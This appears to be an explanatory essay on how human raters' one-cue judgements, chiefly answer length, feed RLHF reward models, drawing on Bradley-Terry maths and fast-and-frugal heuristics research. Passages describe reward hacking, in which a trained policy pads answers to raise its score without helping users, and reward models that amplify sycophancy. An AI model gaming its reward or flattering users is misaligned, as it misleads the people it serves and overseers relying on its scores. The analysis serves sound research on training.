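# When human raters judge AI answers by one obvious feature and reward models learn to do the same

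## How a rater's choice becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their answers. A rater, usually a paid worker, reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. Developers collect many such choices, train a reward model to predict them, and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The method suits tasks such as explaining or advising, where nobody can write down a formula for a good result. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces its origins to economics, philosophy and optimal control. The method depends on the raters, who are often short of time and may decide by something they can see at a glance, such as which answer is longer or sounds surer.

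Suppose a user asks how to keep a loaf of bread from going stale. Answer A says in two sentences to keep it in a bread box at room temperature for a day or two and freeze whatever is left. Answer B spends six paragraphs on crust, crumb, humidity and slicing, in the tone of an expert baker, and recommends the refrigerator. A is right. Bread goes mouldy more slowly in a refrigerator but stale faster, because its starch recrystallises more quickly at that temperature. A rater who doesn't bake and has one minute to compare the answers can either spend it looking this up or read both answers and go by impression. This rater goes by impression and picks B because it seems to be written by someone who knows about bread.

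### The choice and the record of it

This rater used length as a cue, an observable feature of an answer from which a person infers a quality that is harder to observe. The baker's tone was another cue. A cue's validity is how often it points to the better of two answers, counting only pairs whose answers differ on that cue. If the longer answer is better in 70 of 100 pairs with unequal lengths, length has a validity of 0.7 in those pairs. In a set of arithmetic questions, it might have a validity of 0.5, which is no better than chance. Validity therefore depends on the collection of pairs in which it is measured.

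A rater who judges answers only by length makes a one-cue choice. Psychologists study a similar rule called take-the-best, which checks cues in order of validity and decides by the first one that differs between the options. If length has a validity of 0.7 and the rater has a minute to decide, choosing by length alone may be sensible.

Checking facts takes raters the most effort. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowdworkers to mark ten kinds of error in the outputs of several language models of the time. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the workers reached 0.94 on whether an answer had refused the request, which is easy to see, and 0.64 on whether it contained a factual error. A separate group scored the same outputs for overall quality from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. Factual errors lowered those scores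 much less than refusals did. Hosking and colleagues suggest that raters look for shortcuts, so they rely more on superficial properties than on ones that take effort to check.

The rater's choice then goes into a dataset as a preference pair, which consists of two answers to one prompt and a label showing which one won. Little else about the choice is kept. Lambert describes rating forms with five or eight grades, running from "A is much better" to "B is much better", and notes that developers who used the eight-grade form still reduced each grade to a win or loss before training. A win also means only that the rater chose that answer over the other, and both may be wrong.

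The reason for the choice is missing too. In the bread example, the dataset shows that B won, but not whether it won for its paragraphs, its tone or its advice about the refrigerator. A rater may have weighed correctness, safety, politeness and clarity, but the model in training receives one signal for all of them. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, warn that the model may pick up superficial patterns from that signal, such as favouring longer or more polite answers. The signal is also weak. When they trained ten language models to tell preferred answers from rejected ones in a public dataset of conversations from the AI company Anthropic, none reached 0.74 on text alone, on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

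### The reward model

Developers next fit a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the score. To connect scores with choices they usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of choosing an answer is a logistic function of the difference between two scores. For a prompt x and answers A and B,

P(B beats A) = σ(r(x, B) − r(x, A)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

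The predicted chance that a rater picks an answer depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change it. A difference of 0 gives each answer a 50% chance, a difference of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer 73%, and a difference of 3 gives it 95%. If the reward model currently gives B a score of 1.4 and A a score of 0.2, the difference is 1.2 and the predicted chance that a rater picks B is 77%.

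Fitting means adjusting the reward model until the recorded choices become as probable as possible. The loss for one pair is

loss = −log σ(score of the winner − score of the loser),

and training lowers its sum over the whole dataset. In the bread example the loss is 0.26, because the rater picked the answer that the model already favoured. Had the rater picked A, the loss would have been 1.46, and training would have pushed the two scores toward each other and eventually past each other. Enough choices like the one for B, and whatever distinguishes B from A in general comes to raise the score.

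The logistic curve rests on an assumption about how raters make mistakes. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) derives the curve by assuming that random noise with a particular distribution disturbs each comparison of underlying values. Some versions multiply the score difference by a "rationality parameter", which is high for raters who nearly always choose the higher-valued answer and near zero for raters who choose at random. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* that standard practice fixes this parameter at one value for all raters and comparisons. This treats all error as uniform noise, but choosing by a single cue produces a different kind of error.

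Suppose two raters judge 1,000 pairs of answers of unequal length, and the longer answer is better in 700 pairs. The first rater studies each pair properly but chooses wrongly at random in 30% of them. The second always picks the longer answer. Both are right 700 times, so checking their accuracy would not tell them apart. But the first rater picks the longer answer only about 580 times and makes errors in both directions, while all 300 of the second rater's errors favour the longer answer.

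Suppose we fit a separate reward model to each rater's choices, and each model can detect both length and quality. The model fitted to the choices with random slips can learn to score the better answer about 0.85 higher and give length no weight. The model fitted to the other rater's choices can only learn to score by length, because length explains every choice and quality adds nothing. Collecting more pairs would help the first model, but it would only strengthen the second model's mistaken reliance on length.

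Real raters fall between these two cases, and different raters rely on different cues. The contrast is therefore weaker in practice, but the direction of the errors still matters more than their number.

### The policy

In the last step the reward model takes the rater's place. Developers call the language model in training the policy. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more frequent. To keep the policy from drifting into strange text, developers usually subtract a KL penalty (after the statisticians Kullback and Leibler), which grows as the policy's answers become statistically less like those of the starting model. The quantity to maximise is

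average score − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model),

where β sets how much drift costs. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the known solution to this problem: the best policy takes each answer's probability under the starting model, multiplies it by e^(score/β), and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one.

The bread scores differ by 1.2. Suppose A and B are the only possible answers and the starting model writes B 20% of the time. The best policy then writes B 45% of the time with β at 1, 73% with β at 0.5, and more than 99.9% with β at 0.1. Under a light penalty, the policy writes B almost every time, even though the reward model predicted that 77% of raters would choose it. This kind of training moves the policy toward the higher-scoring answer instead of reproducing the split among raters, and a lighter penalty lets it move further.

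The size of the scores matters as well as their order. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. Lamparth and colleagues note that two reward models can therefore rank every pair of answers identically and still produce different policies. A test that measures only how often a reward model picks the same answer as the raters won't detect this difference.

Best-of-n selection favors the same kind of answer without further training. A developer draws n answers from a model and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. If one answer in five resembles B and the reward model scores that type higher, a draw of 16 will contain at least one 97% of the time, and the user will then see an answer of that type.

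Both the rater and the developer have now relied on proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for what is wanted. The rater used length in place of quality, and the developer uses the reward model's score in place of the rater. Reward hacking means raising the score without raising the quality it stands for. The policy doesn't have to intend this. If an extra paragraph about crust raises the score, training makes extra paragraphs more common, whether or not they help anyone store bread.

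Lambert reports that preference data works best when the answers come from the same family of models as the one being trained. How well length predicts quality in such a dataset depends on how those models wrote when the data was collected. Their longer answers may have been longer because they contained more information. Training on the reward model's score then changes how the policy writes, so length may not predict quality equally well in the new answers.

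### Three things that people call "bias"

When researchers report that a reward model has a "length bias", they may mean any of three things, and the remedy depends on which.

Raters may simply like long answers. Some readers want the background on humidity and would still want it after learning that a shorter answer was just as correct. A reward model that favors length for this reason accurately reflects their preference, and removing the effect of length on its scores would make the policy worse for those readers.

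Raters may instead take length as a sign of quality, as in the bread example. That rater would switch to A if told about the refrigerator, because they didn't value the six paragraphs for their own sake. Horter and colleagues have this case in mind when they assume that people hold true preferences which a hasty choice can obscure. The assumption fits the bread rater well but is a poor fit for a reader who enjoys long answers.

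Finally, the reward model may give a feature more weight than raters did. Suppose raters pick the longer of two otherwise similar answers 58% of the time, but the model's scores imply a rate of 75%. The extra weight came from fitting the model, so better raters would not remove it. This can happen whether raters like length itself or take it as a sign of quality.

Comparing the implied percentages with the raters' own choices on the same pairs will expose exaggeration. It is harder to tell whether raters like length itself or infer from it that an answer is better, because in both cases the data show only that they chose the longer answer. Telling these apart takes an experiment, such as telling raters which answer contains the error and checking whether they change their minds. Lamparth and colleagues point out more generally that many different reward functions explain the same set of choices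 equally well, however large the set, so a feature that only accompanies quality can be indistinguishable from one that contributes to it. They add that features of the first kind are partly informative about quality. The rater who went by length was therefore using real information, and a developer who removes length from the score loses some of it.

### Human comparisons in 2026

Programs and language models now judge answers too. In mathematics, a program can compare the final answer with a known solution. A program can also check, in Lambert's example, whether every sentence of a poem about a goldfish starts with the letter g. For other tasks, developers have a language model compare the answers or score each one against a rubric, a written list of what a good answer must contain. Teams new to the field often skip human data because of its cost. Lambert puts a small contract with a data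 vendor at about $500,000.

Professional human workforces still generate datasets for the most popular models, according to Lambert, and some applications ask users to choose between two answers during ordinary use. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported from leaked documents that people were reading ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported that thousands of contractors were helping to improve those models and that several lost the work for using AI to do it. So some of the feedback that companies buy as human probably comes from AI. Lambert writes that the balance of human and AI preference data behind the latest models is unknown, and that as of 2026 no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

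Replacing the rater does not remove the problem of proxies. Lamparth and colleagues' analysis covers rubric scores and automatic checks as well as Bradley-Terry reward models, since each gives the policy a number to raise. A good automatic check tracks the goal much more closely, but no such check exists for advice about bread or for most of what people ask a chatbot to explain.

For questions like that, a rater or reward model has to judge by what is visible in the answer, and a visible feature can be a good guide for years. The bread rater who trusted the longer answer may have been right 70% of the time. When does a cue that worked for the rater stop working for the trained model?

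## Mathematics and simulation: when one cue is enough

Deciding by a single cue often reduces accuracy only slightly, even though it ignores other information. Psychologists and decision theorists worked out why by studying questions with a definite answer, such as which of two cities has more people.

### Take-the-best and the German cities

Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, imagined a person who has to say whether Hamburg or Cologne is larger, doesn't know, and has only memory to go on. Their take-the-best rule has five steps:

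1. If only one of the two names is familiar, choose that city. If neither is, guess. If both are, go on.
2. Recall the most valid cue for both cities, for example whether each has a soccer team in the top league.
3. Check whether the cue separates them, which means that one city has the feature and the other doesn't, as far as the person knows.
4. If it does, stop looking. If it doesn't, go back to step 2 with the next most valid cue.
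5. Choose the city that has the feature. If no cue separates the two, guess.

Nothing else the person knows affects the choice. If the first cue that separates the cities favors Hamburg, the person chooses Hamburg, even if every later cue favors Cologne.

Gigerenzer and Goldstein tried the rule on the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, using nine yes-or-no cues. The soccer cue picks the larger city in 87% of the pairs it separates, so its validity is 0.87. Being the national capital has a validity of 1, but it separates only 2% of pairs, since one of the two cities has to be Berlin. Having a university has a validity of 0.71 and separates 51% of pairs. Whether a city lay in East Germany has a validity of 0.51, barely above chance.

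A cue's effect on a set of choices depends on both its validity and how often it separates the options. Two AI answers rarely have exactly the same number of words, so a rater who uses take-the-best and checks length first will almost always choose by length alone.

The test simulated 500 people of each of 504 types. The types differed in how many cities a person recognised and how much the person knew about them. Each person judged all 3,403 pairs of cities. The competing methods used everything the person knew. Tallying counts the cues in each city's favour, weighted tallying first multiplies each cue by its validity, and multiple regression calculates the weights that best fit the data, allowing for overlap between cues. Regression also used the true populations to calculate its weights.

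Averaged over all levels of knowledge, take-the-best and weighted tallying were right in 65.8% of pairs, regression in 65.7% and tallying in 65.6%. Take-the-best looked up an average of 5.9 of the 20 cue values per pair. Two other linear rules did worse, at about 62%, because they counted known negative facts against familiar cities and therefore often chose a city the person had never heard of. The gap disappeared when Gigerenzer and Goldstein added the recognition step to these rules as well.

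A simpler version of the rule, which checks the cues in random order, still scored 64.7%. Ranking the cues by validity added only about one percentage point, so the result is weaker support for take-the-best in particular. Most of the accuracy came from recognising names and knowing whether each cue indicates a higher or lower value.

The simulation also produced cases in which people who knew more did worse. Someone who recognises half of the cities and knows nothing else about them will find only one name familiar in about half of the pairs. Choosing the familiar city is right 80% of the time, a figure that Gigerenzer and Goldstein took from a survey of 26 students in Chicago. In the other half the person guesses, so their overall accuracy is 65%. Someone who recognises every city and knows nothing else has to guess every time and gets 50%.

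### What ecological rationality claims

In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton describe the wider research programme behind such tests as the study of ecological rationality, the fit between a decision rule and the environment where it is used. Researchers judge a rule by its results in that environment, not by whether it weighs all the evidence. They then ask which environments it succeeds in and which it fails in.

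On this view, no rule is good or bad in itself, so a rule's success with German cities is not yet evidence about AI answers. "Less is more" means that there is often a point beyond which more information or calculation lowers accuracy, even if they take no time or effort. It does not mean that people should use as little information as possible. Whether people actually decide by such rules is a separate question that requires experiments.

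### Twenty datasets

Because one set of cities could be a lucky choice, Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein ran the comparison on 20 datasets in 1999, with questions such as which of two Chicago high schools has the higher dropout rate, which house costs more or which mammal sleeps longer. They used cross-validation, fitting each method to half of the data and testing it on the other half. Hogarth and Karelaia (2004), in *Ignoring information in binary choice with continuous variables*, give the average accuracy on the unseen half as 71% for take-the-best, 69% for equal weights (tallying) and 68% for regression. Take-the-best looked up 2.4 cues per decision, while the other two methods looked up 7.7.

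Those tests used yes-or-no cues, which may have been unfair to regression because turning a house's floor area into "large" or "small" discards detail that regression could have used. With exact numerical values, regression and take-the-best both improved to 76%. Any difference between two numbers is enough to stop take-the-best's search, so with exact values it uses only the single best cue. This evidence is better described as a surprising tie with regression than as a win for take-the-best.

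The usual explanation is statistical. When a method learns from a sample, its prediction error has three parts:

total error = bias² + variance + noise.

Bias is the gap between the truth and what the method would learn on average over many samples. Variance measures how much the result changes from one sample to the next. Gigerenzer and Brighton illustrate the trade-off with London's daily temperatures in 2000. They fitted curves of increasing flexibility to random samples of 30 days. A fairly simple curve, a polynomial of degree four, predicted the temperatures best. The most flexible curves passed closest to the sampled temperatures but predicted less well because they had also fitted random variation in the sample.

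Regression has the same weakness when it must estimate many weights from few cases. Take-the-best ignores how the cues overlap, which makes its estimates cruder but more stable from sample to sample. Gigerenzer and Brighton conclude that its advantage comes from this lower variance and should be largest when observations are few or noisy.

### How often one continuous cue is right

For length or any other cue that comes in amounts, the accuracy of a one-cue choice follows from how strongly the cue correlates with quality. Hogarth and Karelaia derive it as follows. Let X be an answer's length and Y its quality, each measured in standard deviations from the average of the pool. Suppose that the two are jointly normal with correlation ρ, which is above zero. Then

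Y = ρX + ε,

where ε is the part of quality that has nothing to do with length and has variance 1 − ρ². For two answers A and B drawn at random,

Y_A − Y_B = ρ(X_A − X_B) + (ε_A − ε_B).

Say that A is longer by d standard deviations. Picking A is right if its head start, ρd, is larger than whatever B gains from the unrelated part, ε_B − ε_A. That gain is normal with mean 0 and variance 2(1 − ρ²), so

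P(right, given d) = Φ(ρd / √(2(1 − ρ²))),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z.

The accuracy over all pairs is the average of this over every possible d. Hogarth and Karelaia leave it as an integral, but it has a simple closed form. Liu, Carlson and Kelley (2019) write the same probability as the sum of two equal terms, one for pairs where both differences are positive and one for pairs where both are negative, so the remaining step is to find how often the signs agree.

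Divide both differences by √2. The length difference becomes a standard normal variable U, and the quality difference becomes ρU + √(1 − ρ²)V, where V is another standard normal variable independent of U. Now plot U and V as a point on a plane. Every direction from the centre is equally likely. One line through the centre separates positive from negative length differences, another does the same for quality, and the two lines cross at an angle of arccos(ρ). The signs disagree only in the two wedges between the lines, which together take up arccos(ρ)/π of the full circle. Everywhere else the longer answer is the better one:

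P(right) = 1 − arccos(ρ)/π = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π.

With no correlation, this gives 50%, the same as guessing. If length correlates with quality at 0.3, always picking the longer answer is right in 59.7% of pairs. At 0.5 it is right in 66.7%, so a rater can still be wrong a third of the time even when the correlation looks substantial. A validity of 0.7, the figure used for the bread rater, needs a correlation of 0.59.

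The average hides large differences between pairs. Putting numbers into the formula for a given d shows how accuracy rises with the gap in length:

| Gap in length (standard deviations) | Right at ρ = 0.3 | Right at ρ = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 54% | 58% |
| 1 | 59% | 66% |
| 2 | 67% | 79% |
| 3 | 75% | 89% |

If the standard deviation of answer length is 100 words, a rater who prefers an answer because it is 50 words longer does little better than chance. Half of all random pairs differ by less than 0.95 standard deviations, and only about 16% differ by more than two.

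Hogarth and Karelaia point out that the formula for a given gap assumes only that the part of quality unrelated to length is normally distributed. The formula for the average also assumes that length and quality are normal. Word counts usually have a long upper tail, but this may not matter much, because the longer answer also has the larger logarithm of length, so one can use the logarithm instead if it is closer to normal.

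The assumption that quality rises with length at a constant rate is a more serious worry. An answer about a loaf of bread may stop improving before it reaches six paragraphs. If so, the formula overstates how reliable length is as a cue for the pairs with the widest gaps in length, where it predicts the highest reliability.

### One cue against several

A rater can usually see several features of an answer at a glance. Suppose that length correlates with quality at 0.5, the number of concrete details at 0.3 and a confident tone at 0.1. Should the rater combine all three features or judge by length alone?

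Hogarth and Karelaia show that the best single cue beats an equally weighted sum of k cues when

ρ₁ / (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρₖ) > 1 / √(k(1 + (k − 1)r)),

where ρ₁ is the best cue's correlation with quality and r is the average correlation among the cues themselves. The left side is large when one cue is much better than the rest. The right side shrinks as the cues become more alike, because a cue that mostly repeats the others adds little new information and still gets a full vote.

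In the example, length has 0.5 of a total of 0.9, or 0.56. If the three cues are unrelated to one another, the right side is 0.58 and the sum wins narrowly. If longer answers also tend to contain more details and sound surer, so that the cues correlate with one another at 0.5, the right side drops to 0.41 and length alone wins. The accuracies are:

| Rule | Unrelated cues | Cues correlated at 0.5 |
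| --- | --- | --- |
| Length alone | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Equal weights | 67.4% | 62.0% |
| Ideal weights | 70.2% | 68.3% |

The ideal weights perform best in both columns, but someone has to estimate them. With few observations, regression partly fits chance patterns, so Hogarth and Karelaia reduce the share of variation that it appears to explain. In the right-hand column, length alone explains 25% of the variation in quality. If regression explains 29.5% in the answers used to fit it, length alone is still the better choice under their condition when there are 34 or fewer of those answers.

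They tested the theory on artificial datasets, with ten observations for fitting and ten for testing. In one group of datasets, five cues of very unequal strength had an average correlation of 0.6 with each other. The best cue alone was right in 80% of test pairs, regression in 78% and equal weights in 67%. When the average correlation was only 0.1, the best cue did worst, at 72%, compared with 84% for regression and 82% for equal weights. The weakly correlated cues also explained more of the outcome together, so part of this change comes from the extra information that the methods using all five cues had. Regression did worse in testing than even the corrected formula predicted, especially with five cues.

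Hogarth and Karelaia add that people don't have to use the same rule for every pair. A rater could judge by length when one answer is far longer and consider other features when the lengths are similar.

### Why later cues rarely change the decision

These conditions describe averages over many pairs. In *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics*, Şimşek instead examined how often a simple rule makes the same choice as a full linear rule on single decisions. The linear rule multiplies the difference between the options on each cue by a weight, adds the results and chooses by the sign of the total. Three kinds of structure let a simpler rule reach the same choice.

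The simplest case is dominance, where one option is at least as good as the other on every cue and better on at least one. Any rule that uses the cues in the right direction will choose that option.

Cumulative dominance is weaker and more common. Şimşek's example compares two piles of US coins. One holds six dollar coins, four fifty-cent coins and two ten-cent coins, and the other holds three, five and one. The first pile has fewer fifty-cent coins, so it doesn't dominate in the stricter sense. But its running total, counted from the most valuable coins down, is higher at every stage: 6 against 3, then 10 against 8, then 12 against 9. The first pile must therefore be worth more, and we can tell this from the order of the coins' values without knowing the values themselves. Comparing only the number of dollar coins gives the same answer.

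Weights are noncompensatory when each is larger than all later weights together, as with 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. If the cues are yes-or-no, later cues cannot outweigh the first cue that separates the options, even together. This guarantee fails for cues that come in amounts. For example, a dollar coin is worth more than a fifty-cent coin and a ten-cent coin together, but less than three fifty-cent coins.

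Şimşek measured all three in 51 datasets from fields such as medicine, sports, ecology and economics, with 3 to 21 cues each. The table shows results for the original numerical data and for a version that reduced every numerical cue to "high" or "low". The figures are averages over the datasets, except in the last row, which gives a median.

| | Numerical cues | Yes-or-no cues |
| --- | --- | --- |
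| Pairs with dominance | 25% | 51% |
| Pairs with cumulative dominance | 58% | 87% |
| Linear rules with noncompensatory weights | – | 17% |
| Pairs where the first separating cue agrees with the linear rule | 85% | 96% |

Noncompensatory weights were rare. In 32 of the 51 datasets, fewer than 1% of the fitted rules had them. Yet the first cue alone nearly always gave the same decision as the weighted sum of all the cues.

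Choosing by the first cue that separates two options can nearly always match a weighted sum of all the cues, even when later cues can together outweigh an earlier one. Take three yes-or-no cues with weights 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. These weights are not noncompensatory, since 0.3 and 0.2 together exceed 0.4. But the first cue is outweighed only if both of the others favor the other option. If each option has each feature with a probability of one half, independently of everything else, that happens in one pair in 32. The first separating cue agrees with the sum in the other 97%. Noncompensatory weights would guarantee agreement in every pair, a much stronger guarantee than a rater needs.

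A choice can agree with the linear rule and still be wrong, since the linear rule itself was right in 79% of pairs on average with numerical cues. Going by the first cue that separated the two options kept 96% of the linear rule's accuracy in the median dataset, but only 51% in the worst one. Şimşek also took the order of the cues from the fitted linear rule, so the results show what a one-cue rule can achieve when it is given a good order, which take-the-best has to find for itself.

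Gigerenzer and Brighton built an artificial environment with noncompensatory, uncorrelated cues, which should suit take-the-best perfectly. They compared the rule with a more laborious version that recalculates each cue's validity for the pairs still undecided. The laborious version was more accurate in this environment, but take-the-best was more accurate in another artificial environment where the cues overlapped heavily. Neither version had any noticeable bias, so both results depended on how much the learned order of cues varied between samples.

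Gigerenzer and Brighton also report a condition, which Katsikopoulos and Martignon derived in 2006, under which take-the-best is the best possible rule for cues that make their mistakes independently of one another. If a cue with validity v has odds of v/(1 − v), the condition is that every cue's odds are higher than the odds of all later cues multiplied together. Validities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 meet the condition, because the odds are 9, 2.33 and 1.5, and 9 is more than 2.33 × 1.5 = 3.5. Validities of 0.7, 0.65 and 0.6 don't meet it, because the first cue's odds are 2.33 and the other two cues' odds multiply to about 2.79. In that case, if length is the cue with validity 0.7 and favours the longer answer, but both weaker cues favour the shorter one, the rater should pick the shorter answer.

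### Is it ever best to ignore information?

*Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (Parpart, Jones and Love, 2018) argues that discarding information is never the best choice, at least if effort doesn't count. Its models add a prior to regression, which is an assumption about the weights made before seeing any data. In one model, the prior specifies the direction in which each cue points and pulls all the weights toward zero. With no pull, this is close to ordinary regression. As the pull grows without limit, differences between the weights vanish relative to their size, the data stop mattering and the model just counts cues. In another model, the prior suppresses information about how the cues overlap. With a suitable decision step, an infinitely strong prior makes this model choose exactly as take-the-best does.

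The simple rules and regression are then two ends of one scale, with many models in between. Parpart and colleagues ran both models on the 20 datasets from 1999. In every dataset, a prior of intermediate strength performed best, giving some information less weight but never discarding it. The amount of data also mattered. In predicting house prices, take-the-best beat ordinary regression with 20 training cases but lost to it with 100.

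Much of the disagreement is about what to compare the simple rule with. Gigerenzer and Brighton are right that it can beat ordinary regression even when gathering more information takes no effort. But ignoring information isn't the best policy, because, as Parpart and colleagues point out, using the same information more cautiously does better still. Şimşek's linear rule was cautious in this way, since its fitting method kept the weights small, and the first cue alone still achieved most of the rule's accuracy. Relying on one good cue does reduce accuracy, but usually only slightly.

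The argument also deliberately ignores the limits of the person who decides. A rule that gives every cue a little weight requires looking at every cue. The argument is therefore a poor objection to relying on one cue when a rater has only a minute, but a good one when a developer can have a computer weigh everything in the answer.

Chater, Oaksford and colleagues (2003), in *Fast, frugal, and rational*, used the German cities again to compare take-the-best with methods common in psychology and machine learning: a small neural network, a decision tree and two models that judge a new pair by its resemblance to remembered ones. Take-the-best was more accurate when the methods had seen few examples, but with more examples the others did about as well or slightly better. Chater and colleagues concluded that take-the-best's accuracy gives no strong reason to prefer it as a model of how people think.

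Their test covered all pairs of cities, including those the methods had trained on, so a method could score better by memorising. In 2006 Brighton repeated the comparison using only unseen cases. Gigerenzer and Brighton report that take-the-best then beat every competitor at every training size, and that results were similar across the 20 datasets. This answers the point about accuracy for the methods tested, but it doesn't answer Parpart and colleagues, because the comparison didn't include their intermediate models.

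The speed advantage of take-the-best is also open to question. Chater and colleagues note that checking fewer cues saves time only if the mind retrieves them one by one, since a mind that retrieves many at once could combine them all just as quickly. Raters can see length, layout and tone more or less together, so combining them may take almost no extra time, but they have to look up facts one at a time.

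Chater and colleagues also argue that success in an environment cannot replace the ordinary standards of probability. A bird's wing may be close to the best aerodynamic design although the bird calculates nothing, but explaining why the wing works still requires aerodynamics. Similarly, a rater may choose by length without thinking about correlations, but when this works, it is because length correlates with quality. This seems right, and it is useful in practice because someone who knows why a shortcut works can tell in advance when it will fail.

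### What a rater's environment must be like

The researchers who studied German cities could calculate each cue's validity from the known populations, but a rater comparing explanations of stale bread normally has no correct answers to check against. The random-order result suggests that a rough idea of the cues may be enough if the rater knows whether each one counts for or against an answer, but that can differ between kinds of request. Suppose length has a validity of 0.7 in requests for explanations and 0.4 in requests for a one-line answer, and 30% of the pairs are one-line requests. Its validity over the whole pool is 0.61, so picking the longer answer looks sensible. In the one-line requests, however, the rater would do better by always picking the shorter answer.

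It also matters which cues the rater leaves out. If long answers also tend to be confident and neatly formatted, those features add little information beyond length, so the rater loses little by ignoring them. But a factual check can reveal something that length doesn't, and it may well be more valid than length. Hogarth and Karelaia's conditions don't justify skipping such a cue, and the only good reason to skip it is the time and effort it takes.

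The calculation can include the time spent checking. Suppose that checking the facts takes three extra minutes and raises accuracy to 90% regardless of the answers' lengths, and that each minute is worth a tenth as much as a correct choice. Checking is then worthwhile only if it adds more than 30 percentage points, which means that length alone would be right less than 60% of the time. With a correlation of 0.5, this is true of pairs whose lengths differ by less than 0.62 standard deviations, about a third of the total. The rater should check those pairs and pick the longer answer in the rest. If each minute were worth half as much, the threshold would be 75%, and checking would be worthwhile for most pairs. But this calculation counts only the value of each choice by itself, and leaves out what a reward model learns from thousands of them.

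The other main argument for simple rules, that samples are small, applies more to raters than to developers. A person who has seen the right answer to a few dozen comparisons can't estimate many weights reliably. The argument doesn't justify relying on length in a reward model trained on many thousands of pairs, unless the choices in those pairs provide no better cue.

Finally, the pool of answers must not depend on the rule the rater uses to judge them. German cities did not found soccer clubs to seem large, so the soccer cue was as good at the end of the simulation as at the start. A rater is in a similar position when comparing answers from a model that has never been trained on choices made by length. That changes once developers train the model on those choices and draw the next pairs of answers from it.

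## Mathematics and simulation: how a useful cue stops working

Judging answers by length can work well for a rater and still harm the training that uses those judgments. Fairly simple mathematics shows how the reward model learns this shortcut and what happens when a policy is trained with that reward model.

### A shortcut and a value can look the same

Suppose every answer is either long or short and either right or wrong. Ana wants right answers but finds length quicker to judge, so she checks length first and considers correctness only when the lengths match. Ben values length for its own sake. He gives an answer 1 point for being long and 0.5 for being right, then picks the answer with the higher total.

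Ana and Ben make the same choice in every pair. When the lengths differ, Ben gives the long answer at least 1 point and the short one at most 0.5, so he picks the long one, as Ana does. When the lengths match, both pick the correct answer. Ben's weights are noncompensatory, meaning that correctness can never make up for a difference in length.

If lengths were measured in words, Ben might choose a right answer over a wrong one that was 20 words longer, but Ana wouldn't. This would only show which rule each of them follows, because someone who truly cared about length above everything else would make the same choices as Ana.

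The reward model cannot learn the difference, because its Bradley-Terry loss does not depend on why the raters chose as they did. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) splits this loss into a constant and a term that measures how far the predicted choice probabilities are from those in the data. With enough data, fitting finds a set of scores that reproduces the data's probabilities if one exists, and otherwise finds the closest match.

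Suppose Ana also slips at random in 10% of her choices, and the data contain every kind of unequal pair equally often. She picks a long right answer over a long wrong one 90% of the time, and a long wrong answer over a short right one 90% of the time. Scores that matched both rates would predict that she picks the long right answer over the short right one 99% of the time, but she does so only 90% of the time, so no scores fit her exactly. The reward model's closest fit gives about 2.5 points for length and 1.3 for correctness. Those scores describe a rater very much like Ben, even though Ana cares only about correctness.

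A better learning method would not solve this by itself. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat behaviour as the result of a reward function (what the person wants) and a planner (how the person turns wants into actions, including all their biases). They prove that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, given a suitable planner. Ana could want right answers and take a shortcut, want long answers and choose well, or want short answers and choose badly nearly every time.

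Preferring simple explanations does not rule out the last one, absurd as it sounds. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Reversing both the wants and the planner takes very little extra code, so the absurd explanation is about as simple as its opposite. Some of the simplest explanations are empty, such as that the person wants nothing and just happens to act this way. A learner therefore needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are about what people want or how they go wrong and cannot be learned from observation.

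Their learner is given what the person would do in every situation, so the result still applies if we tell raters which answer contains the error. If Ana then switches, we conclude that she wanted the right answer all along, which is sensible but assumes that people choose better when they know more. Armstrong and Mindermann think such assumptions can be found, because people often agree about when somebody else is being irrational and so must already share some of them.

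### Errors that do not average out

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) point out in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that adding more raters doesn't cancel out errors that lean in one direction, even if the raters never influence one another. A large enough group could cancel out the shortcut only if the raters' errors were random noise, as the standard model assumes. The paper offers a hypothesis to test, that stressful working conditions might shift what raters reward. It reports no measured effect, but the argument applies to any habit that raters share.

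Suppose the shorter of two answers is right. If each rater errs at random 30% of the time, a majority of 11 raters is right 92% of the time, and a majority of 101 is almost never wrong. If instead each rater has a 60% chance of picking the longer answer because of its length, and otherwise checks the facts and chooses correctly, adding raters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. A majority of 11 is then wrong 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 is wrong 98% of the time.

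A reward model fits probabilities instead of counting majorities, so how strongly raters prefer one answer in each pair matters too. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the condition under which a reward model favors answers that agree with a user's false belief, and the same algebra applies to long and short answers. The condition depends on the log-odds that raters pick the long answer, averaged over every pair with one long and one short answer. If a Bradley-Terry model can fit the raters' choices, it gives long answers a higher average score exactly when this average is above zero.

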